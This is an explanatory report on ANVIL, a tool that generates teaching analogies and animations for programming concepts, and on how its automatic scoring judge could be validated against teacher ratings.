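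The educators in the focus groups valued the analogies as a way to open a lecture or start a discussion, and some wanted to use the text without the video. They thought a system that returned only a finished video would be impractical, because they needed to change the video's objects, wording and pace without learning Manim. They thought the videos were better suited to study outside lectures.

A lecturer who will read and adapt every analogy gains little from a pass or fail verdict, but could still use the property scores as a checklist. For example, the lecturer could generate three analogies for a stack, look first at any property that scored 1 or 2, and replace an analogy that can't be fixed easily. Choosing one analogy over another because it scored 4 rather than 3 makes less sense, because the educators themselves often disagreed about that difference.

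The classroom evidence also comes from videos that a person had edited. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (Noviello, Sibia and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners given narrated animations made with ANVIL with beginners given written explanations of the same code. The lead author first corrected the animations' timing and layout and checked that they fit the course. Among 151 students in Delft, those given animations did better on exercises immediately afterwards, mainly on while loops. Among 961 students at the University of Toronto Mississauga, there was no overall difference, and neither group of students did better in the final exam.

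These results don't show whether ANVIL's automatic scores predict learning. The study covered at most five topics, and the researchers didn't compare animations made from high-scoring analogies with those made from low-scoring ones.

The most useful next step toward making the text judge a trustworthy filter would be to have at least two teachers rate the 50 analogies it has already scored. They should work separately, without seeing the animations or the judge's scores, and mark each property as missing, misleading or sound. At three minutes per analogy, each teacher would need two and a half hours, and with about five properties per analogy, each would produce about 250 ratings. Because ratings of the same analogy are related, the 250 ratings would provide less information than 250 independent ones, but much more than 50 overall verdicts.

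Fifty analogies would still contain too few bad ones to establish a high catch rate. The researchers could collect more from ANVIL's output on harder topics, then copy the faults they find into good analogies. They should report results separately for missing properties, misleading mappings and steps in the wrong order. They would also need to repeat the test if a newer model replaced GPT-4o as the generator.

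Until someone collects those ratings, a lecturer should read every analogy before using it. That takes about an hour for a course with 20 concepts.
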